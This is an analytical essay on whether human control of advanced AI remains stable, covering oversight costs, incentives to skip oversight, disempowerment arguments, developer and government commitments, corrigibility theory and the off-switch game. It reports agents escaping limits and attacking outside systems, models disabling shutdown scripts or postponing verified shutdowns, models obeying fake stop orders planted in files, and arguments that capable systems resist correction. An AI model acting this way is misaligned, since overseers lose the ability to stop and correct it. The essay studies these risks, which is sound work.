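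Some of the work OpenAI did during the pauses should remain useful. It separated risky work from the internet and from other internal networks. It also built Control Room, which Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes as a central system for watching the models' tasks and stopping them. These safeguards could make the next pause shorter, though it could be longer if the next model can get around them.

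### Uses that people give up

When a request is refused, the user loses something even if the developer loses nothing. For Anthropic's classifiers, this loss is small and has fallen sharply. In a million harmless requests, the first version would have caused about 3,800 extra refusals, while the second would refuse about 500.

Oversight reduces a model's usefulness more when the same skill can serve good and bad ends. OpenAI's tests showed that the GPT-6.2 models were considerably better than their predecessor at exploiting software flaws, so the company tightened its default restrictions. According to Infobae, OpenAI concedes that this blocks some legitimate research into security flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for the cybersecurity work it does permit. OpenAI hasn't quantified the loss, which would be hard to do because nobody records the work that people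 would have done without the restrictions.

OpenAI's internal restrictions also limit what its models can do. The company cut off its most advanced models' internet access during training, and a research agent without live internet access can't do everything a connected one can.

OpenAI still charges developers 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, even though it extended its monitoring in the meantime. The price may not reflect OpenAI's costs, since the company may be absorbing the expense. But efficiency gains in AI models are evidently large enough, for now, to keep the cost of overseeing them from showing up in prices.

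### Does oversight stay cheap if AI does the checking?

OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most of its security work, and that its safeguards will then scale with the models' capabilities. This is the main reason to think oversight will remain affordable. AI checkers are cheap and as fast as the systems they watch, and developers can run as many as they need.

However, people still handle the cases that the AI checker passes on to them. Let N be the number of actions to check, c the price of an AI check, f the fraction of actions that go on to a person, and h the cost of that person's time per case. The total is

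N(c + fh).

Suppose an AI check costs one cent, one action in a thousand goes to a person, and each of those cases takes $20 worth of the person's time. Overseeing an action then costs an average of 3 cents, of which 2 cents pay for the person. If the price of an AI check falls by 90%, the cost per action falls by only 30%, to 2.1 cents. If the number of actions doubles at the same time, the total bill rises by 40%. These figures are invented, but with any figures, people account for a growing share of the cost as AI checks get cheaper. Eventually, the cost per action can fall much further only if a smaller share of actions goes to people or each human review costs less.

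The number of actions can grow very fast. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 in nine months, while output per developer rose 1.7 times. This spending was on the tool, not on oversight, but someone or something has to check what the tool produces.

Developers could lower f by telling the AI checker to refer fewer cases to people. To know whether that was safe, they would have to test the checker, for example by having people examine a random sample of the actions it approved. If they examine n actions and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of violations among approved actions is below about 3/n. Finding none in 3,000 actions would therefore put the rate below about one in a thousand. At ten minutes per action, this would take 500 hours, or about a month's work for three people.

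Encouragingly, the sample size doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the same three people could do the job for a million actions a month or for ten million. But a rate of one in a thousand allows up to 1,000 missed violations in a million actions and 10,000 in ten million. Keeping the number below 1,000 at the higher volume would take 30,000 samples and about 30 people. And if a single violation could be disastrous, sampling is hardly any use, because people would have to examine three million actions to show that fewer than one in a million was a violation.

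Sampling is therefore a low-effort way to oversee AI systems when individual mistakes are tolerable, as they are in most of what these systems do today. For the few actions that could end human control, overseers need to prevent the violation, for instance by withholding the permission it would require. This causes delays and means giving up some uses of the system.

The calculation also assumes that the people examining the sample would recognise a violation. As the work gets harder to follow, they become less likely to do so, and each case would take longer to judge, which raises h. An AI assistant could help them, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may have the same blind spots as the checker. Overseers would then need another independent check, and the cost of each layer would depend on how much they trusted the one below.

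As with Gilpin's dominant states, the exhaustion claim depends on whether the cost of control grows faster than the income that pays for it. More work alone raises both, so oversight takes a larger share of income only if the cost of overseeing each task rises relative to what the task earns. Anthropic's classifiers show that engineers can cut that cost by a factor of more than 20 in about a year when the oversight task is well defined. Monitoring agents is newer and less well defined. OpenAI's figure of 20% is a single estimate, made soon after the company introduced the system, and we would need several more estimates on successive models to tell whether the cost is rising or falling.

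## Will competing developers and states keep paying for oversight?

A developer that can afford oversight may still go without it. OpenAI can afford to monitor its agents, but a rival that spent the money on faster models and released them without waiting for checks could take some of OpenAI's customers. People might then lose control of systems they had the means to control, because nobody wanted to be the only one paying for oversight.

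### A game with two developers

Suppose that two developers each earn 100 a year and that oversight costs 10. A developer that skips oversight can sell sooner and more cheaply, so it takes 30 from a rival that doesn't skip. Skipping also makes accidents more likely, and each skipper causes an expected loss of 15 to both developers, for example because customers lose faith in AI generally. The numbers are invented. The first developer's earnings are then:

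| | Rival oversees | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer oversees | 90 | 45 |
| Developer skips | 115 | 70 |

If the rival oversees, a developer earns 100 + 30 − 15 = 115 by skipping oversight instead of 90 by overseeing. If the rival skips, the developer earns 100 − 15 − 15 = 70 by skipping instead of 100 − 10 − 30 − 15 = 45 by overseeing. Skipping earns more whatever the rival does, so both developers skip and earn 70 each, although they would each earn 90 if both oversaw.

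The gain from skipping is 25 in both columns. It equals

c + s − d,

where c is the cost of oversight (10), s is the business at stake (30) and d is the skipper's own share of the damage it causes (15). A penalty above 25 would make oversight the better choice. But if the authorities catch only half of all skippers, the fine has to be above 50, and if they catch a fifth, it has to be above 125, which is more than a skipper earns.

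Even if engineers cut c to zero, a developer still gains 15 by skipping oversight if doing so wins it 30 in business. If skipping wins no customers and c is unchanged, a developer loses 5 by skipping, so both developers pay for oversight to avoid their own accidents, even without a penalty for skipping it. The incentive to skip therefore depends heavily on whether safeguards delay releases or block requests that customers care about, and on whether customers prefer to buy from a careful supplier.

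Accidents can also change the calculation by raising a developer's estimate of d. If the estimate rose from 15 to above 40, the developer would pay for oversight even if its rival didn't. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2026, when it paused training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the estimate could fall again after a few years without accidents, and it leaves out harm to everyone who isn't a developer.

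More competitors strengthen the incentive to skip oversight. In this example, a developer that skips oversight does 30 of damage in total, and with two developers it bears half of that. If ten developers shared the same damage equally, it would bear only 3. It would then gain by saving the 10 that oversight costs, even if it won no customers.

Developers do meet year after year, which helps. Suppose each oversees for as long as the other does, and skips for good once the other has skipped. A developer that cheats gets 115 once and 70 a year from then on, instead of 90 every year. Let δ be how much it values next year's earnings relative to this year's. Cheating doesn't pay if

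90 ≥ 115(1 − δ) + 70δ,

which means that δ must be at least 0.56. Most companies value next year's profits much more highly than that, so two rivals might go on paying for oversight with no regulator at all. But each has to notice when the other stops. If that takes two years, δ has to be at least 0.75, and if it takes four, at least 0.86. There also has to be a next round worth playing. A developer that thinks a short lead will decide the whole race has little reason to care about its rival's later revenge.

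Press coverage can expose some of what developers do wrong. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca et al., 2025) discusses the press as a possible substitute for regulation. It describes how a public backlash made Apple apologise and ask users' permission before staff reviewed their recordings. A Vox investigation also exposed contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. In both cases journalists found something they could explain to the public in a sentence. It would be harder for them to discover that a developer had quietly halved its checks on internal agents.

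### Selection among AI systems

Competition could reduce oversight even if no developer were willing to skip it for profit. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that companies and armies under competitive pressure will end up with AI agents that replace people, deceive others and gain power. His argument requires only customers and investors, who already exist, whereas the earlier argument about selection among machines applied only once machines could maintain themselves.

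In the game, a developer that refuses on principle to skip oversight earns 45 while its rival earns 115, so it has less to invest the next year. Suppose careful developers double in size each year and careless ones grow to two and a half times their size. If the careless ones start with 1% of the market, they have half of it after about 21 years, without anyone having to make a bad decision. That is slow by the standards of AI, and it would leave governments time to act.

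Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, so selection among AI systems needn't produce the drives for self-preservation and dominance that animals have. But one of them accepts in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that there could be grave danger without human supervision, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If supervision is what keeps selection harmless, we need to know whether competitors will keep supervising their systems.

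Markets might weed out self-serving systems, since firms don't like waste. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) worked out when this would happen. In their model, each firm runs one machine. People decide how much electricity the machine gets, and its software splits the output between goods for people and new machines, which carry copies of the same software. An efficient machine makes exactly one replacement and turns the rest of its output into goods. A rogue variant, which might arise from a copying error, makes slightly more than one replacement.

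If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can keep rogue machines from spreading. When a rogue's copies sell for nothing, its owner has no reason to give it enough electricity to make extra copies. If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, a rogue gets as much electricity as any other machine and outgrows the others. The only stable equilibrium is then one in which machines produce only more machines and people consume nothing.

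The surprising case is the one in between. Here buyers see how many machines a seller's machine made, with an error of at most a. A rogue that makes h copies gives itself away only when the reading is above 1 + a, because no efficient machine could produce such a reading. Suppose buyers scrap all the copies whenever that happens. The average number that survive is then

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x. Ely and Szentes prove that for some h slightly above 1 this is greater than 1, so the rogue spreads. It is true however small a is, and the only stable equilibrium is again the one in which people consume nothing.

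Suppose errors range up to 10% and become steadily rarer towards the extremes. A rogue that makes 1% too many copies is detected only 0.5% of the time, so its numbers grow by about 0.5% a generation. If it makes 2% too many, it is detected 2% of the time and its numbers just fail to grow. Small deviations get through because they are hard to tell from noise.

The theorem does not specify how fast the rogues grow, however. At 0.5% a generation, they need about 140 generations to double. If buyers' errors were at most 1% instead of 10%, the most successful rogue would grow by about 0.005% a generation and need about 14,000 generations to double. Cutting the maximum error tenfold therefore makes doubling take about a hundred times as long. In this model, no level of monitoring keeps buyers safe forever, but precise enough monitoring can protect them for a very long time.

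The result also depends on extreme errors being very rare. If all errors up to 10% were equally likely, the rogue with 1% too many copies would be detected 5% of the time, and scrapping its copies would be enough to stop it. People in the model can only price machines and decide how much power to give them. They can't repair the software, whereas real developers retrain their models all the time. Still, Ely and Szentes give a good reason not to leave small lapses to the market, which is that customers punish only the failures they can see, so somebody else has to pay to make the rest visible.

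### Could the penalties wear away?

Someone has to impose the penalty in the game, such as a government, a court or customers who leave. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that all of these could weaken as AI spreads. They think economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers receive about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to keep its workers content than one that depends on their taxes.

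Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that cede control to AI systems. The leading firms could then spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. This would be instability in the strict sense, because weaker penalties would lead more firms to skip oversight, and those firms would have more money and power to weaken the penalties further. No AI system would have to plan a takeover, and it wouldn't help much if each system did what its owner wanted. Firms and workers would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to make worthless, leaving fewer people able to check the work.

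This is an argument about incentives, and the historical evidence is mostly against it. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, despite a great deal of automation. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to others, while AI might compete with people at nearly all mental work. They are probably right that we could learn little from the record about a technology like that. But that also leaves little evidence for their forecast, and a government that still depended on its voters would have many years to respond.

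AI systems could also gain power without people losing any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over others, which one party can have only if another is subject to it, from the power to do things, which both can gain together. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gets rich, and her patients can do more too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power to do things, so it doesn't immediately follow that people would end up with less. Bales thinks they still might, for instance if AI systems took scarce resources or used their abilities to dominate people. But he finds that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI.

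Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power and sets the gradual route aside, so he doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues directly, but his distinction helps with their argument. Suppose that people's share of spending fell from 60% to 10% while the economy grew tenfold. For every 60 they used to spend, they would now have 100, so they could buy more than before, but they would direct only a tenth of all spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Shares of influence always add up to 100%, so any share that AI systems gain is lost by people, however rich people become. Control depends more on that share than on what people can buy.

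### What developers have promised

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it wouldn't pause if it had no significant lead over its competitors. The game predicts this, because a developer that pauses whatever its rivals do bears the whole burden, and its rivals gain more by skipping the pause than by joining it. The old pledge bound only Anthropic, which was free to change it. This is strong evidence that a company won't keep a promise to itself when keeping it means falling behind.

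Promises about openness have done better, perhaps because they cost less than a pause. An open letter such as *Pacing the Frontier*, from July 2026, commits nobody to spending anything. The September pledges went further. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same promise for his company.

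Anthropic began doing this within about a month. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from the non-profit METR now have company hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons section of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

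Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) bars evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess. But developers still choose their own evaluators, and CNA notes that experts see this as a threat to independence. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. No law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement, though doing so would attract attention.

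OpenAI followed on 16 November by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of evaluations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the agreements are only a first step.

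Evaluators don't penalize developers that skip oversight, but they can help rivals and the public notice sooner. Mutual restraint can't last without that. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise at once, which is encouraging because a developer willing to accept oversight as long as its rival did would do the same. OpenAI then delivered something weaker, which is less encouraging. Both arrangements are new, and neither company has yet had to accept a damaging report that it could have suppressed.

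### What governments have added

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from getting into computer systems they shouldn't.
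2. An internal team that tests whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which hears from the other layers and sees that problems get fixed.

The companies have to organise all this themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord isn't a law, doesn't create a government auditor and doesn't settle on one way of testing. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the document is one page long and that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". In October he also announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

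In the game, then, the accord sets the penalty at zero, though it may still do some good. A company that signed and then skipped its audits would be breaking a public promise, and might face a claim that it misled its customers. The regular meetings give rivals a chance to agree on what counts as skipping, which they must do before they can hold one another to their commitments. The accord also allows that its measures could later become law.

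Laws apply to developers that would never sign a pledge. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers pay for compliance and the public pays for the regulator. This is the only measure here with a large penalty, but the fine can still be smaller than the gain from skipping oversight. In the game, a player that gained 25 by skipping, and took in 130 in total, would pay a fine of at most about 4.

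The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market, and these powers matter more. If a quarter of the skipper's 130 came from Europe, losing that market would cost it about 32, which is enough to deter it if it expects the Commission to find out and act. An audit law like Illinois's can be useful without a heavy fine, because audits make skipping easier to detect. If an audit raises the chance of catching a skipper from 20% to 80%, the fine needed to deter skipping falls from 125 to about 31.

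### Restraint between states

A penalty for skipping oversight that applies in only one country puts that country's developers at a disadvantage. The developer under the law oversees its system and earns 45, while its foreign rival skips oversight and earns 115. Together they earn more than if both had skipped (160 against 140), but the developer that oversees earns 25 less than it would have in that case and will complain to its government. This is one reason it matters whether the United States and China can reach an agreement.

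The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the talks would take place by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will staff each end of the channel. In *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the same newspaper reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

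Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, they also promised to cooperate more on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough, and the meeting came days after Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to AI technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same gathering Trump rejected global regulation that might constrain AI.

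None of this obliges either country to slow down or spend money on oversight. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. So far, the dialogue requires little of either side, which makes it likely to last but weak evidence that they would accept a burdensome limit.

States might also restrain each other without an agreement or a world government. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this mutual assured AI malfunction. A state's rivals would have good reason to sabotage its AI project if they thought it would let that state dominate them or was about to get out of control. They would start with cyberattacks and bomb data centres as a last resort. Each state would know this and hold back,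 and it would lose less ground by doing so because its rivals would be holding back too.

The main objection to deterrence by sabotage is that states may not be able to tell when a rival is close to building dangerous AI. A nuclear missile launch is easy to recognise, but an AI project can pass a dangerous point inside an ordinary data centre, through software improvements that satellites can't detect. If a state stands to gain 25 units from a secret project and has a 20% chance of being found out, the loss from sabotage has to exceed 125 units to deter it. Sabotage that only delays the project by a few months might not cause a loss that large.

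Mistakes in the other direction could be worse. Suppose that each of two states has a 2% chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has crossed the line. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 55%, and a single mistake could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make their warnings clear in advance and let inspectors into data centres, which would reduce both kinds of error. But inspections require states to cooperate, and deterrence was supposed to work without cooperation.

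AI agents that escape their limits add to the danger. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks what would happen if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure on their own, as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government data portal. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. A working hotline would help if whoever answered it knew what the agents were doing.

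## Could a more capable system help to keep itself under control?

Overseers would have less to do if the system did some of the correcting itself. It might report its own mistakes, leave its off switch alone and repair broken safeguards. Developers would then save less by skipping oversight, and each gain in capability would make the system better at helping its overseers as well as harder to oversee. This is the main reason to think control could be stable.

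AI researchers call this disposition corrigibility. A corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown, and helps its overseers to correct it. Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who set out the problem in 2014, wanted such a system to be honest with its overseers and to repair their safety measures if they broke. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for less. His agent must shut down when somebody presses a button, and must not try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to switch it off. Such an agent would help people notice that something is wrong, which they would have to do alone if it merely didn't resist shutdown.

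### A ravine or a balance beam

In *Corrigibility*, written in 2017, Christiano argued that a system doesn't have to be perfectly corrigible at the start, because one that is corrigible enough will tend to become more so. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers build an agent that does what its overseer would want it to do now, instead of pursuing a long-term goal of its own.
2. Overseers want to be able to switch the agent off, and they don't want it to lie to them. The agent can predict this without a detailed picture of human values, and a smarter agent should predict it better.
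3. The agent may still be wrong about other things its overseer wants. But it knows that the overseer would like it to be less wrong, so it helps to find and correct its errors.
4. When it helps to build a successor, it tries to give the successor the overseer's preferences and not a copy of its own distorted version. The distortion therefore shrinks over time.

Christiano thinks that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a system could start from a wide range of points and still move towards it. He therefore expects small mistakes by developers to correct themselves. He contrasts this with an agent that cooperates only because it shares its overseer's long-term values. If those values diverged even slightly, the agent and the overseer would become adversaries.

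Suppose that each new generation of a system introduces 2 units of error, and that a corrigible system removes half of the error it inherits. If the error starts at 8 units, it falls to 6, then 5, and eventually settles at 4. But suppose that a system with more than 10 units misunderstands its overseers so badly that it protects its errors, and the inherited error grows by a fifth in each generation, on top of the 2 new units. If the error starts at 12, it rises to 16.4, then 21.7, and keeps rising. A system that had settled at 4 would recover from a shock that added 5 units, but not from one that added 7. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows where the threshold lies for a real system, or whether it would move as the system became more capable.

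Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would move it out of the basin, and that developers would have to design systems to make such changes unlikely. He also grants that a system could learn corrigibility from examples and still fail in unfamiliar situations, so corrigibility can't protect people against unreliable learning.

*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which developers test a system, understand what went wrong and design a fix. If the basin is only that, it is only as broad as the developers' ability to notice and understand problems, and a corrigible system would help mainly by not interfering with their work.

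### Why a good planner might resist correction

Soares and his MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky doubt that a highly capable system would stay in any such basin. They argue in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody changes them. A person who thinks murder is wrong would refuse a pill that made them enjoy it, even though they wouldn't mind it afterward. Similarly, an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from giving it a different one.

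Yudkowsky and Soares also think that deference conflicts with competence. Solving hard problems means finding ways round obstacles, often unanticipated ones, and a safeguard that blocks a task is an obstacle too. Training a system to be more capable would therefore strengthen the kind of thinking that gets round safeguards. Developers could train it to make an exception for its overseers, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the result to be fragile. The system might learn something that looked like corrigibility in every test but differed from it once the system was much smarter.

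*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes a puzzle that MIRI gave to mathematicians. An AI scores outcomes by how well it follows instructions, but if somebody presses a button, it should switch to a second score that rewards shutting down cleanly. An AI that cares only about the first score will try to prevent the press. The obvious fix is to combine the two scores into one, which equals the first if nobody presses the button and the second if somebody does.

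Suppose the AI expects 10 points from carrying on and 6 from shutting down. It still gains 4 points by keeping people away from the shutdown button. Developers can raise the shutdown score to 10, which makes the AI indifferent. But if a setback then lowers the score it expects from carrying on to 7, it gains 3 points by getting somebody to press the button, for instance by frightening them. MIRI held several workshops on the problem, and nobody found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that far more effort has gone into subjects such as string theory.

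The puzzle shows that it is hard to add an off switch to an agent that ranks outcomes by a score. Christiano proposes a different kind of agent, which shuts down because its overseer wants it to at that moment. Yudkowsky worries that such an agent might behave well while weak, then reinterpret the principle behind its good behaviour when it became smarter. Christiano answers that the principle would shape how the agent reasoned, rather than being a rule it stopped to reconsider.

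They disagree about what kind of agent will result from training, and a toy model can't settle that. Developers increasingly reward agents for completing long tasks, which seems more likely to produce the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### The off-switch game

Another way to get deference is to make the system unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. If the person always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, because good actions go ahead and bad ones don't.

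The robot waits because it can learn something from the person's decision. If the person pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from a press and would do at least as well by following its own best guess.

But people make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot is 60% confident it is good. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits for a person who judges correctly 95% of the time, a good action goes ahead 95% of the time and a bad one 5%. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 5.5 on average, so the robot defers. At 99% confidence, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so the robot acts without waiting.

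The general rule for this example is simple. Let p be the robot's confidence that the action is good, with p at least 50%, and let r be the chance that the person judges rightly. Acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p + r − 1), so waiting is better by

10(r − p).

The robot defers to the person as long as the person is more reliable than the robot is confident in its own judgement. As the robot's judgement becomes better than the person's, the robot loses its reason to defer.

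Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same trade-off when an action can have any value and the robot's belief about that value follows a bell curve. The gain from waiting is then

σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty. E[π′] measures how strongly, on average, the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person is discerning. The second term is the robot's expected loss if the person overruled it at random.

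A robot that stops deferring to people doesn't always serve them badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that the robot is overconfident. If it is 99% confident but right only 90% of the time, it will act even though acting is actually worth 8 and waiting is worth 8.5.

### What would restore the incentive

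The most direct remedy is better human judgement. A person whose tools made them right 99.5% of the time would be worth consulting even when the AI was 99% confident. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if the person can't see what the AI sees, the AI may have a reason to disable its off switch even when the person reasons perfectly from the information they have. Simple fixes, such as telling the person more or the AI less, can make the problem worse.

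High stakes also give the system more reason to wait. Suppose that a bad action loses 1,000 instead of 10. At 99% confidence, acting is now worth −0.1 and waiting is worth 8.9. The incentive to wait returns once a bad action loses more than about 52, a little over five times what a good action gains. Deference might therefore last longest for decisions that could end human control. This requires the system to recognise how much people would lose, and people to remain 95% reliable in the cases the system gets wrong, which may well be the hardest cases.

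Developers could also keep the system less certain about what people want than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this makes the system less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They note that the robot in their game can learn only from the person. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Christiano adds that if a system's method of working out what people want were even slightly wrong, which he thinks is inevitable, the system would end up opposing them.

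Alternatively, the system could value deference for its own sake. In the ±10 example, the robot never gains more than 0.5 by ignoring a person who is right 95% of the time, so a bonus of slightly more than 0.5 for waiting would always be enough. But if the stakes were ±1,000, the bonus would have to exceed 50. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids this problem by scoring safety separately from the task and ranking it higher. It proves that the higher-ranked scores still prevail when they contain some error. It also proves that no general method can verify that an arbitrary agent is still safe after somebody has hacked it, although checks over a limited number of steps remain feasible. Developers would still have to train a system that really had these priorities.

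### Do current models stop when told to?

In an experiment published in 2025, the non-profit Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. Some models, notably OpenAI's o3, disabled the shutdown script and carried on. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When these researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade answered that in its own tests clearer instructions reduced the resistance but didn't always remove it.

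Another ambiguity is that a model may not know who is telling it to stop. To study this, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, cut off recordings of AI agents at work partway through, inserted a request to stop, and observed what a model did next. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in total. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its trusted operator.

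The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on software repairs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions. The results for command-line tasks show how much the signature check mattered:

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Obeyed a fake request (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
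| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

For the last column, the researchers hid a fake order to stop in a file or database result that the model read while working, again with no way to check it. Gemini obeyed 26 of the 32 fake orders, while Qwen obeyed none but also ignored nearly half of the real ones. If a model stops for anybody, whoever can reach it controls it, so reluctance to obey unverified orders isn't necessarily a fault. Most of the models obeyed real orders far more often when they could verify them, which is encouraging because signatures require few resources.

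Some models kept working after confirming that a shutdown request was genuine. In the real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had verified the request. Kimi verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In about a quarter of the failures in these sessions, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. This resembles the off-switch game, where a model that is sure its work is valuable has little reason to stop, even if it has no aversion to shutdown itself.

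But not every failure was resistance. In 18.5% of the explained failures in the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop and did not ask for more time, but chose the "postpone" action. A model's stated reasons are also unreliable evidence of why it acted. In the software repairs, about half of the failures had no stated reason.

These tests measure whether a system is willing to stop, and the operator could have ended the process anyway. Willingness still matters when there are many agents. If an operator told 1,000 copies to stop and each had an independent 0.3% chance of carrying on, about three would do so, or about 117 if the chance were 11.7%. The operator would need a way to stop those copies without their cooperation. As with other tests, low rates of carrying on are weak evidence about a patient system that is hiding its aims.

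### When AI builds the overseers

AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that developers decide what a system sees and what its training rewards, and can alter its internal workings directly. Developers can also restore the system to an earlier state and repeat an experiment as often as they like, which no employer could do with a worker. Belrose and Pope add that each generation of controllable AI can help to control the next, and they see no obvious point at which this has to stop, even at very high levels of capability.

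Critics reply that this evidence comes from systems that aren't more capable than people. A much more capable system might be able to tell a test from the real world, and then testing wouldn't show developers how it would behave if it had a real chance to take over.

Belrose and Pope think training would tend to dismantle any machinery a system had for secret plotting, since the system could use the same resources for the task it is being trained on. Critics answer that training rewards behaviour, and that systems with many different aims could behave equally well until training was over. Neither side has shown what would happen in a system well beyond human ability.

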